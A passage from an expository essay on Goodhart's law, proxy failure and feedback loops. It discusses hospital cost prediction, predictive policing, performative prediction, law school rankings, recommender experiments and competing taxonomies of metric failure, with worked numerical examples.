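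The hospital programme allowed a firmer test, because its data cover both cost and illness. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used the dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues released, which contains artificial patients who statistically resemble the real ones. They trained two models to predict cost. One used 150 features, and the other used only the 128 that described the patient's current health, leaving out past costs and demographic details. For every size of programme they tried, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also selected more Black patients. The programme's developers could have made this improvement without a new label, but they would have had to accept lower accuracy at predicting cost.

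### Whether this is Goodhart's law

Goodhart wrote about a regularity that collapses under pressure, and Strathern about a measure that *ceases* to be good. But in the hospital study, cost would have been just as poor a guide to need if no hospital had ever used it to choose patients. Researchers had known for at least two decades that the United States spent less on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs. On this view, the study describes an invalid measurement, a much older problem than Goodhart's law, and applying that law here would stretch it to cover every bad proxy. It would also suggest the wrong remedy, because someone who blames pressure will try to rely less on the score, which won't make cost a better measure of illness.

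That argument is right about the label, but it omits how selection affects the average error. Suppose two groups are equally large and equally ill, and a score overstates the illness of one group by a quarter of a standard deviation and understates that of the other by the same amount. If a hospital accepts the top half of patients by score, 40% of them will come from the understated group. If it accepts only the top 3%, 24% will. Each patient's error is the same in both cases, but the average overstatement among accepted patients rises from 0.05 to 0.13 standard deviations, because the stricter threshold admits a larger proportion of patients whose illness the score overstates.

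This is very close to regressional Goodhart, but the average overstatement in this example can't exceed 0.25, however strict the threshold, whereas with normally distributed noise it has no limit. The error also keeps falling on the same people. A patient whose whole group generates lower costs will lose out every year, whereas an applicant who has bad luck in one exam may have good luck in the next.

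A better reason to see Goodhart's law here is that developers were also optimising. They want accurate algorithms, and they measure accuracy by how well an algorithm predicts cost. The Society of Actuaries used cost prediction to evaluate the ten most widely used algorithms, including the one in the study. Accuracy on cost is therefore itself a metric, standing in for accuracy on illness. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three algorithms, and ranking them by how much of total cost they captured gives exactly the reverse order of ranking them by how much chronic illness they captured. A buyer who chose the best predictor of cost would have chosen the worst predictor of illness. The two models that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues compared show the same conflict, even though both predict the same label.

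Both comparisons involve very few models and show only that the two kinds of accuracy can conflict. A stronger case would need evidence that commercial algorithms got worse at finding sick patients as they got better at predicting cost. The hospital data can't provide this because they cover only one commercial algorithm over three years. On present evidence, Goodhart's law does not explain why cost was a bad measure of need, but it may well explain why competition between developers did not correct the problem.

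## How decisions change the data on which later decisions rest

The hospital in the cost study used predicted costs to choose patients for extra help. Extra help changes what a patient costs, and the next year's predictions start from those changed costs. This is an example of a *feedback loop*, in which someone uses a metric to make a decision, the decision changes the world or the records of it, and the metric's next value depends on the result. A feedback loop can widen the gap between a metric and the value it stands for even if nobody games the metric.

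### What a decision can change

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) distinguishes five feedback loops by what a decision affects. A bank that lends according to a credit score could set off all of them. The bank can learn whether people repay only by lending to them, so its decisions determine which outcomes it can use to improve the score (a *model* loop). People it turns down may stop applying, which changes the pool of applicants (a *sampling* loop). A new loan adds an entry to the borrower's credit record (a *feature* loop). A high interest rate may cause a default that would not have happened at a lower rate (an *outcome* loop). A loan that pays for training may permanently raise the borrower's earnings (an *individual* loop).

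Model and sampling loops change who appears in the data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) connects them with unrepresentative samples, and feature and outcome loops with measurement errors. The type of loop affects how the bank could discover its mistake. If it has wrongly refused a group of reliable people, they are still reliable, and lending to a few of them would show it. But if its interest rate has pushed a borrower into default, the default is real and the records are correct, so the bank would have to compare that borrower with similar people who paid a lower rate.

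### A health-cost score over three rounds

Suppose a hospital treats two groups of patients, A and B, that are equally large and equally sick. Without extra help, a patient in group A costs $6,000 a year and a patient in group B costs $4,000, because group B has worse access to care. The hospital scores each patient by their cost last year. It can afford an average of five extra appointments per patient, and it gives a patient one more than that for every $1,000 their score is above the average and one fewer for every $1,000 below. In the first round, group A patients get six extra appointments each and group B patients get four.

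What happens next depends on how an appointment affects costs. It may add $500 to the year's bill because the doctor orders tests and prescribes drugs, or it may save $500 by preventing emergencies while the underlying illness stays the same.

| | Scores of A and B if help adds cost | Difference | Scores of A and B if help saves cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $6,000 and $4,000 | $2,000 | $6,000 and $4,000 | $2,000 |
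| After round 1 | $9,000 and $6,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 and $2,000 | $1,000 |
| After round 2 | $9,250 and $5,750 | $3,500 | $3,250 and $1,750 | $1,500 |
| After round 3 | $9,375 and $5,625 | $3,750 | $3,125 and $1,875 | $1,250 |

The groups are equally sick, so the whole difference between their scores is error. If help adds cost, the error almost doubles in three rounds and approaches $4,000, at which point patients in group A get seven appointments and those in group B get three. If help saves cost, the error shrinks and settles at about $1,333. It falls and rises along the way because the first round of help makes group A look cheaper, so the hospital gives group A less help and its patients have more emergencies.

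Both columns follow the same rule. If d is the difference between the scores, then

next d = 2,000 + s × d,

where s is 0.5 if help adds cost and −0.5 if it saves cost. The difference settles at 2,000/(1 − s). If each appointment added $1,000 or more, s would be at least 1 and the difference would keep growing until group B got no appointments at all.

Real programmes like the one in the cost study seem to do some of both, so the two effects may partly cancel out. Even in the favourable column, the hospital gives more help to group A than to an equally sick group B.

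### Where the police look for crime

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where to send patrols. Officers record the crimes they come across on patrol, and these records feed the next forecast. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled this as an urn of coloured balls, with red balls for crimes recorded in area A and black balls for those recorded in area B. Each day someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the only officer to the area it stands for. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. Crimes in the other area add no balls that day because no officer is there to record them.

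The model assumes, in the police's favour, that officers find crime at the true rate wherever they go. Even if both areas have the same rate, the share of patrols that goes to area A will settle at a level determined by chance and by the balls in the urn at the start. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run share is equally likely, so in one city out of five, one of the areas will end up with more than 90% of the patrols. If it starts with many balls, the share will probably stay close to the starting proportions, even if those came from biased records. In both cases, nobody could learn from the data that the areas have the same crime rate.

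Suppose that a visit to area A finds a crime 10% of the time and a visit to area B 11% of the time. Ensign and colleagues show that, in their model of predictive policing, the share of patrols sent to B approaches 100%. A visit to B adds a tenth more recorded crimes on average than a visit to A, and each recorded crime brings more visits to the area where it was found, so B's advantage compounds.

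However, this result describes the very long run. The number of black balls grows roughly as the 1.1 power of the number of red ones. If the two start equal, the number of red balls must grow about 3.5-billion-fold before area B gets 90% of the patrols. In a real city, early luck and old records would matter far more than a difference of one percentage point in crime.

Software that discards old data can go wrong much faster, because recent patrols make up more of the data that remains. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with records from Oakland, California. They filled the urn with balls representing 609 past incidents from the area with the most and 379 from the area with the second most, and each ball had a 1% chance of being removed each day. Estimates of drug use implied that the first area should get 56.7% of the patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days the urn converged on sending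 all of them there. The researchers also simulated PredPol, a commercial system. Its forecasts fluctuated wildly between runs and did not converge on the right split.

Residents can also report crimes, regardless of where the patrols are. If these reports have half the weight in the urn, and residents report crime at its true rate, the paper's formula gives area B about 54% of the patrols in the 10% and 11% example. This is close to its 52% share of the crime, so most of the problem is gone. Real reports are less reliable, because people in some areas are less willing to call the police. The simulated version of PredPol also seemed vulnerable to runaway feedback even with many reports.

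Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that gives less weight to crimes found where patrols go most often. Suppose two areas both have a 10% crime rate, but over 1,000 days an officer visits the first 900 times and the second 100 times. The officer will find about 90 crimes in the first and 10 in the second. If the police keep each record from the first area with a probability of 10% and each record from the second with a probability of 90%, they will have about nine from each. If the second area's rate is 11% instead, they will have about 9 and 9.9, which matches the ratio of the two crime rates. Survey statisticians use the same idea when some people are more likely than others to be in a sample.

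In the simulations, this correction brought both the urn and PredPol close to the right split. The police don't need to alter the software, only to filter the records they put into it. But they must keep patrolling both areas, because an area that nobody patrols provides no records to reweight. If officers overlook more offences in one area than in the other, the corrected records will still be wrong, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might then fail.

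The urn model also leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, sending more of them to an area will reduce crime there, which works against the runaway effect. The loop would then change how much crime people commit as well as what the police observe.

### When a prediction changes what it predicts

Economists argued about such loops long before software could cause them. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern held that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because people would act on a published forecast and so change the outcome. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) describe the reply that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in 1954. Suppose that forecasting 40% of the vote for a candidate would lead to a result of 44%, and forecasting 60% would lead to 56%. If the result changes smoothly with the forecast, some forecast in between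 must come true once published.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, extended this question to machine learning. *Performative prediction* is prediction that changes the distribution of the outcomes it predicts. Let θ stand for a model's adjustable parameters, and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results when someone puts that model to use. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's error on a case Z. Ordinary machine learning looks for the θ with the lowest average loss on a fixed distribution. Here, the model's true average loss is its *performative risk*,

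PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Changing θ therefore changes both the predictions and the cases to predict. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that result from using the first model, so retraining it on those data would give the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which can also represent a bank's borrowers. Half of the borrowers are risky (X = 1) and half are safe (X = −1). The model predicts a default probability of ½ + θX, but the real probability is

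½ + μX + εθX.

Here μ is the part of the risk that exists without any prediction, and ε measures the prediction's effect on the risk, which may arise because the bank charges more when the predicted risk is high. If μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, then 60% of the risky borrowers default before the bank uses a model. A model trained on those data predicts 60%, the bank raises these borrowers' interest rates, and 62% default. The retrained model predicts 62%, and 62.4% default. With further retraining, the prediction and the default rate soon settle at 62.5%, which corresponds to the stable model θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.125.

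The optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.167. It predicts that 66.7% of the risky borrowers will default, but only 63.3% do. Despite this exaggeration, its average squared error is slightly lower than the stable model's (0.2333 compared with 0.2344), because exaggerated predictions push default rates further from 50%, the rate at which outcomes are hardest to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to *learning*, which means fitting the data as they are.

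"Optimal" here means only that the model has the lowest prediction error. Compared with the stable model, the optimal one causes more defaults among the risky borrowers and fewer among the safe ones. If the bank wants to help risky borrowers repay, both models are worse than making no predictions, since only 60% of those borrowers defaulted without them.

Perdomo and colleagues' main theorem says when retraining will settle. It converges to a single stable model, whichever model it starts from, if

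ε < γ/β.

The *sensitivity* ε limits how far the distribution can move when the model's parameters move by one unit. The researchers measure this movement by the earth mover's distance, the least work it would take to turn one distribution into the other if both were piles of earth. *Strong convexity*, γ, sets a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best model. A high γ means that model has a clearly lower loss than its neighbours. *Smoothness*, β, sets a maximum for how much the slope of the loss can change when a case or the model changes slightly. A low β means a small change in the data exerts only a small pull on the model.

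Moving the model by one unit moves the data by at most ε, which changes the gradient of the loss by at most εβ. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, the next model then moves by at most εβ/γ. If this is less than one, each round of retraining moves the model less than the round before. For squared error in the bank example, β and γ are both 2, so ε must be less than 1. The bank's ε is 0.2, so each retraining reduces the distance from the stable model to a fifth.

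Retraining may never settle if any one of the conditions fails. Suppose all of a traffic app's users avoid a road when the app predicts a jam and take it otherwise. A predicted jam leaves the road empty, and a model retrained on the empty road predicts no jam, which produces one. No stable model exists, because a tiny change in the forecast can reverse the outcome. Retraining can also fail to settle when the loss is linear, even if the model barely affects the data. The slightest slope in the loss makes one end of the permitted range the best choice, and retraining can jump between the two ends forever.

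When the data respond only weakly to the model, and the loss has enough curvature and does not change too sharply with the data, the stable and optimal models are close together. In other cases, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, a stable model can be far from optimal. Retraining does not correct this, because a stable model is already the best fit to the data it produces, so they develop methods that search for the optimal model directly.

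Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves a stronger result in Morgenstern's old debate. If predictions change outcomes but not the features used to make them, it is always possible to find predictions that match the outcomes they produce, on average and within specified groups, even if those outcomes jump suddenly. This may require randomising the predictions. However, such predictions can still be as inaccurate as possible and explain none of the variation in outcomes.

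Suppose, for example, that depositors trust a forecaster so completely that the published probability of a bank run becomes the true probability. A forecast of 50% is then stable and correct on average, but no more informative than a coin toss. Forecasts of 0% and 100% are also correct, but the bank survives under the first and fails under the second. Neither has any error, so the forecaster can't use accuracy to choose between them.

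*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows that a medical prediction model can harm a group of patients and still appear to predict well. For example, if a model predicts that the oldest patients will do badly after an operation, surgeons may stop operating on them. If the operation would have helped, more of these patients will die, and the model will still distinguish patients who survive from those who don't.

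A useful model can also look inaccurate. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that doctors often predict a disease in order to prevent it. If a model correctly gives a group of patients a 30% risk, and treatment reduces that to 10%, the model will appear to have overestimated the risk by 20 points. The paper on harmful prophecies argues that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for their decisions, because it has changed nothing. A hospital that judges its models only by their accuracy after deployment could therefore keep a harmful model and discard a useful one.

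### How rankings change the schools they rank

Public rankings can create feedback loops without any machine learning. In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed deans, professors and other staff to study how American law schools responded to the annual ranking in *U.S. News & World Report*. They use *reactivity* to mean the way people change their behaviour because someone is measuring or judging them.

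Applicants took small differences in rank seriously, even when the schools' underlying scores were almost the same. A school that rose a little, even by luck, could therefore attract students with better grades and test scores. Both counted toward the ranking, so the school could hold or improve its position the next year.

*U.S. News* also asked academics, lawyers and judges to rate the law schools, and their ratings made up 40% of the total score. Few of them knew much about most of the schools, so the previous year's ranking could influence their ratings. Some universities considered rank when deciding how much money to give their law school. Schools in turn spent more to improve what the ranking counted, for example by offering scholarships to applicants with high test scores.

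Some schools also manipulated their figures, but most of this loop works without gaming. Espeland and Sauder's interviews are good evidence of how it works, though they can't show how different the ranking would have been without the loop. Good schools would tend to keep their places anyway. But agreement between the ranking and the schools' reputations is weak evidence that the ranking was right, since each partly shaped the other.

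### What recommender systems learn from their own feeds

A recommender system chooses which videos or posts to show each user and learns from which of them the user watches. Like the officer in the urn model, it collects little evidence about the options it doesn't choose. The usual metric is *engagement*, meaning how much people watch, click or like, and platforms earn money from it directly.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment from spring 2022 on one of China's largest short-video platforms. To discourage late-night use, the platform asked 28 celebrities to record short videos reminding viewers to go to sleep. For about a week, it ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users. The boost stopped for each user once one reminder had appeared.

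The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, 18.5% of the first group and 2.3% of the second received a reminder. Late-night use was 14.75% higher in the first group, and total use was 2.2% higher. Total use returned to normal after about six weeks, but late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign. Users who never opened the app at night during the campaign showed no effect, so the boost seems to have worked only where the platform intended.

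Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated how much some people liked celebrity videos and related material. Because it seldom showed them such videos, it collected little data that could correct the estimate. On their account, the reminders supplied that data, and the system changed its recommendations. The share of gaming videos, for instance, rose by about 4% in relative terms, from 3.9% of recommendations to 4.1%, and stayed there over the following eight weeks. Categories that celebrity fans already watched tended to gain share, while news and books lost it.

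This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The platform randomised who got the boost, but not whether the recommender could learn from the responses. A week of later nights could have started a habit, and that habit would then have changed the recommendations. Users also watched a larger share of the videos they received in almost every category, which could mean better recommendations or a greater appetite for videos. The effect is also surprisingly large. The figures imply that late-night use nearly doubled among people who received a reminder because of the boost, even though each reminder generally lasted less than thirty seconds.

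If Luo and colleagues are right, the campaign failed because the loop made the platform better at predicting what people would watch. The system's errors in predicting engagement had been keeping some people's late-night use down.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, studied a loop that includes users' own choices. In 2023 they paid American users of X to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either the algorithmic one or a chronological one showing posts from accounts they followed. In total, 4,965 people finished the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 11.7% of those assigned to the algorithmic feed followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological one. The group that switched had also moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction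 on an index of opinions about policy and current events. They found no effect on party allegiance or on hostility between the parties.

Moving people off the algorithmic feed had no comparable effect on their opinions or on the accounts they followed. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, whose posts then fill the chronological feed too. Switching off the algorithm would not undo those follows. This may not fully explain the asymmetry, because the people who had already chosen the chronological feed may also have differed from the rest in ways the survey missed.

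### When loops amplify, settle or correct themselves

A loop amplifies an error when a higher reading leads to decisions that raise the next reading, as in the hospital where help added to costs. The strength of the effect depends on how much the decision changes with the metric and how much the data change with the decision. In the hospital example, s is the product of the two. Giving twice as many extra appointments for each $1,000 of score would double s if each appointment had the same effect as before.

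If s is between zero and one, the error grows and then levels off, but it can still end up very large. The loop doubles the original error at s = 0.5 and multiplies it by ten at s = 0.9. Retraining would still converge, and a manager who saw the scores stop changing might well conclude that the system was working. If s is one or more, the error grows until it reaches an outside limit, such as the number of appointments or patrols available.

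When s is negative, the loop counteracts the error. At −0.5 it removes a third of the original error, but no value of s between −1 and zero can remove more than half. Below −1, the readings swing more widely each round. A loop can also amplify an error at one time and reduce it at another. If extra patrols find more crime this month and prevent some next month, a department that retrained its model every week might see amplification where an annual comparison would show the opposite.

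People in a feedback loop can sometimes weaken it. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model people who know that recommendations influence their opinions and respond by consuming less. In the model, these users can prevent or limit unwanted changes in their opinions and still get some benefit from the platform. The result is theoretical, supported by numerical simulations, and assumes that users recognise the influence. The Chinese platform's users had little chance to recognise it, because nobody told them that a video about going to bed might change what they saw for weeks.

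To remove the original error completely, the decision-maker needs evidence that does not depend on earlier decisions, or a way to correct for their effect on the data. In the policing model, residents' reports partly provided such independent evidence, and the reweighting worked because the police knew how often they had visited each area. Without either, collecting more data may not help. In the urn with equal crime rates, the patrols will still follow the chance results of the first few weeks, however many records the officer adds.

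## Whether Goodhart's law is one mechanism or several

Lucky exam marks, farmed rats and patrols that generate their own crime figures all separate a metric from its goal, but they have little else in common. Whether they share a mechanism matters to a regulator whose metric has failed. A single mechanism might have a single remedy, but if there are several, the regulator would first have to work out which one caused the failure.

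### The case for separate mechanisms

Garrabrant began *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the original post on the four classes, by denying that Goodhart's law is a single phenomenon. The post illustrates each class using height as a proxy for basketball ability. Height helps, but a random seven-footer would probably play worse than the best player, who is only 6 feet 3 inches (regressional). Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, had a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk (extremal). Someone who takes up basketball to grow taller will not grow taller as a result (causal). Aspiring professionals may lie about their height (adversarial).

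A coach whose tall recruits played badly would need to know which of these had happened. Measuring the recruits would expose any who had lied about their height, but it would only have confirmed Wadlow's. Some remedies conflict. If the only problem is regressional, Garrabrant advises choosing the highest score anyway, because it is still the best bet. If the problem is extremal, he advises choosing a high score well short of the extreme. Keeping the metric secret may defeat ordinary adversaries. For much cleverer ones, Garrabrant tentatively suggests optimizing a very simple metric so hard that they cannot attach anything else to the winning option, but he concedes that this would run into extremal Goodhart.

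The mechanisms are harder to tell apart by their warning signs than by their remedies. Garrabrant suggests selecting candidates with one metric and then estimating the goal with a second metric whose errors are independent of the first's. The selected candidates will score lower on the second metric, on average, if they were partly lucky on the first or had been coached for it. A lower second score therefore shows that the first was too high but doesn't identify the cause.

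### Objections to the four classes

Manheim and Garrabrant say their four categories do not match the original formulations of Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and the Lucas critique because nobody had stated these formally, and later writers stretched them until it was perhaps unclear what the terms meant. The categories are therefore a proposal for how to use the name "Goodhart's law", and critics can reasonably ask whether it is a good one.

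*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that regressional Goodhart fits neither Strathern's wording nor Goodhart's. If players' average ability keeps rising with height, height was an imperfect measure before the coach used it and is just as good afterwards, so it has not ceased to be a good measure and no regularity has collapsed. The university example supports this, since a mark of 80 predicts the same expected attainment however many applicants the university admits, even though the correlation is weaker among those it admits. This is a problem for Manheim and Garrabrant, who define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between metric and goal.

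A broader definition could include the regressional class by counting every failure to achieve a goal by optimising an imperfect metric, but then almost any disappointing decision would be a case of Goodhart's law. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* favours counting only failures beyond the error that an imperfect correlation makes unavoidable, which excludes the regressional class. It also considers a compromise that would include cases where this error is larger than people expect. North Carolina's school ratings would then be an example only if the officials had underestimated the noise, which is a strange condition for a class that is otherwise purely statistical.

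The same post objects that the adversarial class is too broad. Suppose people who earn up to $50,000 pay 10% of their whole income in tax, and people who earn more pay 15% of theirs. A small raise that takes someone just over $50,000 would add about $2,500 to their tax, so they have a reason to turn it down. Executives at the mortgage company Fannie Mae, whose bonuses rose with reported earnings, inflated the company's accounts. Both are responses to a badly designed incentive, but the government could fix the first by redrawing the tax schedule, while the second calls for auditors. If different remedies justify separating the four classes, they also justify dividing the adversarial class.

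The last objection is that the classes are of different kinds. Regressional and extremal Goodhart are statistical patterns, while adversarial Goodhart depends on who acts. This makes it hard to prove that the classes don't overlap, and they do. Manheim and Garrabrant write that the forms often occur together, and they describe the normal cobra effect as a form of causal Goodhart. Manheim went further in a reply to the post, arguing that every failure involving several agents is a single-agent failure caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination.

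On that view, the link between a metric and the value it stands for can break in three ways, and how it breaks is a separate question from who breaks it. The link between understanding and marks breaks at the same point whether a school gives all its pupils a model essay or a pupil buys one. The remedy still depends on who broke the link, because the school can stop, while the pupil has a reason to get around any ban.

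### One writer's attempt to sort cases

*A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* describes how a writer on the online forum LessWrong applied the four classes to an everyday metric. The goal was good reasoning and communication, and the metric was how often other people agreed with the writer. Two economists who agree because they had the same training were a regressional case. The extremal case was an identical copy of the writer, who would agree with the writer most. Trying to agree more in the hope of reasoning better was a causal error, and flatterers were an adversarial case.

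Power also makes people agree with you, and the writer could not settle which class of Goodhart's law it belonged to. The writer moved it from adversarial to causal, then to regressional, and back to adversarial, and invited readers to argue for extremal. Subordinates who flatter their manager are clearly adversaries in Garrabrant's sense. But a well-meaning manager may notice that speaking forcefully brings agreement, mistake this for better communication, and do it more. This is causal Goodhart, because the manager increases agreement, the metric, without improving the reasoning. If subordinates also flatter the manager, the failure is adversarial too, so two classes apply where the writer was looking for one.

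The regressional and extremal classes were also hard to separate, because a colleague with the same training differs from an identical copy only in degree. The writer kept both because people can use a warning about like-minded colleagues but not one about making copies of themselves. A commenter proposed a sharper rule, under which a regressional metric fails as soon as someone optimises it, while an extremal one works for a while first. The commenter's example of immediate failure was an empty email inbox, which is a decent sign that people have done their work until they set a filter to delete all incoming mail. But setting the filter manipulates the metric, so Manheim and Garrabrant would call this failure causal.

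This was one person's attempt with a few replies, so it cannot show how often people would disagree. Measuring that would require several people to sort the same cases independently. The writer still found the scheme helpful, especially the causal class, where a long list of examples turned out to come from three mistaken beliefs.

### Sorting failures by the regulator's mistake

Mateusz classifies failures by what the regulator got wrong. Besides causal structure, the regulator can also be wrong about *function*, which is how one variable responds to another. For instance, doctors used to advise keeping small children away from allergens, but the immune system needs some exposure to develop tolerance to safe foods. The regulator can also be wrong about *randomness*, which is how outcomes vary by chance, as when planners underestimate how often very severe accidents happen.

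Each kind of mistake can arise for the same three reasons as a mistake about structure: the belief was wrong from the start, it went out of date, or it left out the effects of the regulator's own action. This gives nine types. In this scheme, extremal Goodhart is one kind of mistake about function, and adversarial Goodhart is one way conditions can change after the regulator has learned about them.

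The scheme keeps statistical patterns separate from agents but loses some practical information. It can put a metric that fails because the climate has changed in the same cell as one that fails because people are cheating, even though the cheats will respond to whatever the regulator does next.

Regressional Goodhart fits badly here too. Mateusz explains it as an intervention that affects the metric directly as well as through the goal, but a university that selects applicants with high marks does not affect their luck. Regressional Goodhart also fails Mateusz's condition that a regulator who knew the reason would have acted differently, at least when noise is equally large for every candidate, because the noise then does not change the choice. This agrees with the objection that the regressional class does not belong.

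### A single account of proxy failure

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that one mechanism, which they call *proxy failure*, underlies all these cases. Their team included neuroscientists, an economist and an ecologist, who met almost weekly for more than three years to make sure they were talking about the same thing.

One proposal is that metrics come under pressure to fail when two conditions hold. Agents must be rewarded or selected by the metric, and the system must be complex enough to offer ways of raising the metric that do not serve the goal equally well. Some actions serve only the goal, some serve both, and some raise only the metric. A regulator who rewards the metric hopes for more of the actions that serve both. But actions that raise only the metric are often easier, so agents move towards them, sometimes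 giving up actions that served only the goal. For example, a teacher may give up teaching to drill pupils on past questions.

Agents in this account do not have to be people or have intentions. In addiction, the goal is a person's wellbeing, and the metric is a dopamine signal that the brain uses to judge which actions are worth repeating. A drug raises the signal directly, so the brain overvalues taking the drug without any intent to cheat. Pressure on a metric also does not have to end in failure, because the consequences can limit how far the metric drifts from the goal. A peacock whose tail grows too large will die, and a company that meets its internal targets while losing money will eventually go bankrupt.

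John and colleagues try to fit the four classes into one mechanism by dividing them into problems of inference (regressional and extremal) and problems of control (causal and adversarial). They treat extremal Goodhart as arguably a more general form of regressional Goodhart, and adversarial Goodhart as a special case of causal Goodhart. They then argue that a faulty inference becomes a causal failure once someone acts on it. This last step is weak, because a university that admits applicants with high marks acts on the metric without changing how marks relate to attainment. John and colleagues also say that inference problems that lead to no action are of minor interest to them.

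In one of the 20 commentaries printed with the article, Jakob Kapeller and colleagues object that a metric can fail without any feedback that makes it worse. For example, academic publishers earn profit margins of 20–40%, partly because researchers write and review papers for them without payment. Profit was a poor measure of how well these firms serve science, whether or not the pursuit of profit made the measure worse. John and colleagues responded by distinguishing *open* proxy failure, where the metric is poor for reasons unrelated to its optimisation, from *closed* proxy failure, where optimisation makes it worse. Their original mechanism covers only closed failures. Relying more on the metric will tend to worsen these but may help with open ones.

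The same case can be classified differently depending on the goal. Another commentary discusses the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, a 36-item measure of social ability that researchers usually reduce to one total score, despite evidence that it does not measure the same thing in every population. John and colleagues call this an open failure if the goal is to understand social ability, because that ability is hard to measure, but a closed one if the goal is to publish valid measurements, because competition for journal space favours simple scores.

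John and colleagues accept that proxy failure always depends on a choice of regulator, goal and agent. One commentator observed that addiction is a success for the dopamine system. This dependence is a bigger problem when the account is applied to peacocks than to hospitals, because hospitals usually state their goals. John and colleagues concede that they have no formal model of the unified mechanism, and that nobody has rigorously tested their claim that complexity makes failure more likely. Their account gives a good reason to expect proxy failure wherever shortcuts are easy and rewards are high, but it doesn't identify which link has broken.

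### Five diagnoses of citation counts

Suppose a university wants to hire good researchers, and hires the applicants with the most citations. Each of the five accounts gives a different reason this might go wrong.

| Account | What could go wrong | What a check should find |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Some papers attract citations by luck, and the university hires their authors | New staff's later papers get fewer citations than their earlier ones, even if they never knew how the university chose |
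| Intervention | The university publicises its staff's papers to raise their counts | Papers it picks at random for publicity gain citations, but experts who don't know which they are rate them no higher |
| Incentives | Researchers trade citations because jobs depend on them | Mutual citation rises once the hiring rule is known, mostly among people who need jobs |
| Mismeasurement | Equally good work gets fewer citations in small fields | Papers from before anyone hired by citations show the same shortfall |
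| Feedback | A job makes a researcher more visible, which brings more citations | Old papers by people who narrowly got a job gain more citations than those by people who narrowly missed one |

The check for feedback uses old papers because their quality cannot change after publication. Suppose two groups of applicants average 200 and 198 citations, and only the first group gets jobs. Five years later, the averages for the same papers are 300 and 258. If the groups were otherwise alike, the jobs account for 40 of the 42 citations between them. If the hiring committee treats the new totals as evidence that it chose well, it is partly counting the effect of its own decision.

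Some of these explanations are easy to confuse. A fall in citations after hiring could mean that the new staff had been lucky, or that they had traded citations until they got the job. A trial in which the university keeps its hiring rule secret would help distinguish the two, because luck would still produce the fall but trading for the sake of that job would not. Trading can also involve people who are not applying for the job. The researcher Milind Watve notes in a commentary on John and colleagues that reviewers may press authors to cite the reviewers' work, and that authors may agree to get a paper accepted. Journals also benefit, because their prestige depends on citations.

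Mismeasurement and feedback both put small fields at a disadvantage. Kapeller and colleagues describe a loop in which large fields attract more newcomers and so grow larger, which skews the distribution of citations. Universities then use those citations to judge researchers and departments, which affects who gets noticed. If mismeasurement were the only cause, the disadvantage would stay about the same over time, but the loop should make it grow. A constant error also would not easily explain the h-index's falling correlation with awards, but incentives, feedback or a change in the number of authors per paper could.

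All five may be true at once, and the university would then need to know how much each contributes. Counting more papers per applicant would reduce the effect of luck, and comparing applicants only within their own field would reduce the disadvantage of small fields, but neither would stop researchers from trading citations.

### Where mismeasurement and feedback loops fit

In each of the four classes, the failure begins when someone selects or acts, but a biased label is wrong before that. Once a hospital selects patients by predicted cost, access to care affects the metric in a way the regulator ignored, as private tutoring did with the exam marks. Manheim and Garrabrant assign such cases to regressional or extremal Goodhart. Neither fits well, because poor access lowers costs for a whole group of patients, at ordinary scores as well as extreme ones. The hospital's error fits more easily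 into Mateusz's scheme, as a belief that was wrong from the start, and John and colleagues would call it an open failure.

Feedback loops partly fit the causal class. When a hospital's extra help adds to patients' costs, the hospital has changed a cause of the metric, much as the windmills changed the wind. But the class describes only one round of this, so it cannot show whether the error will level off or keep growing. Manheim and Garrabrant mention evolution, in which one round of selection shapes the candidates for the next, but leave it out of their model as unnecessary for the basic dynamics. Mateusz also sets aside regulators who keep learning while they act, as a much more complex case.

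Self-fulfilling predictions, such as the one that stopped surgeons from operating on the oldest patients, are harder to classify. The relationship between the prediction and the outcome has not collapsed, so by Manheim and Garrabrant's definition there is no Goodhart effect. But if the hospital wanted to know whom an operation would help, the model was predicting the wrong thing from the start, and the surgeons no longer perform the operations that could have shown this.

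## Whether stronger optimisation ends in harm or only in wasted effort

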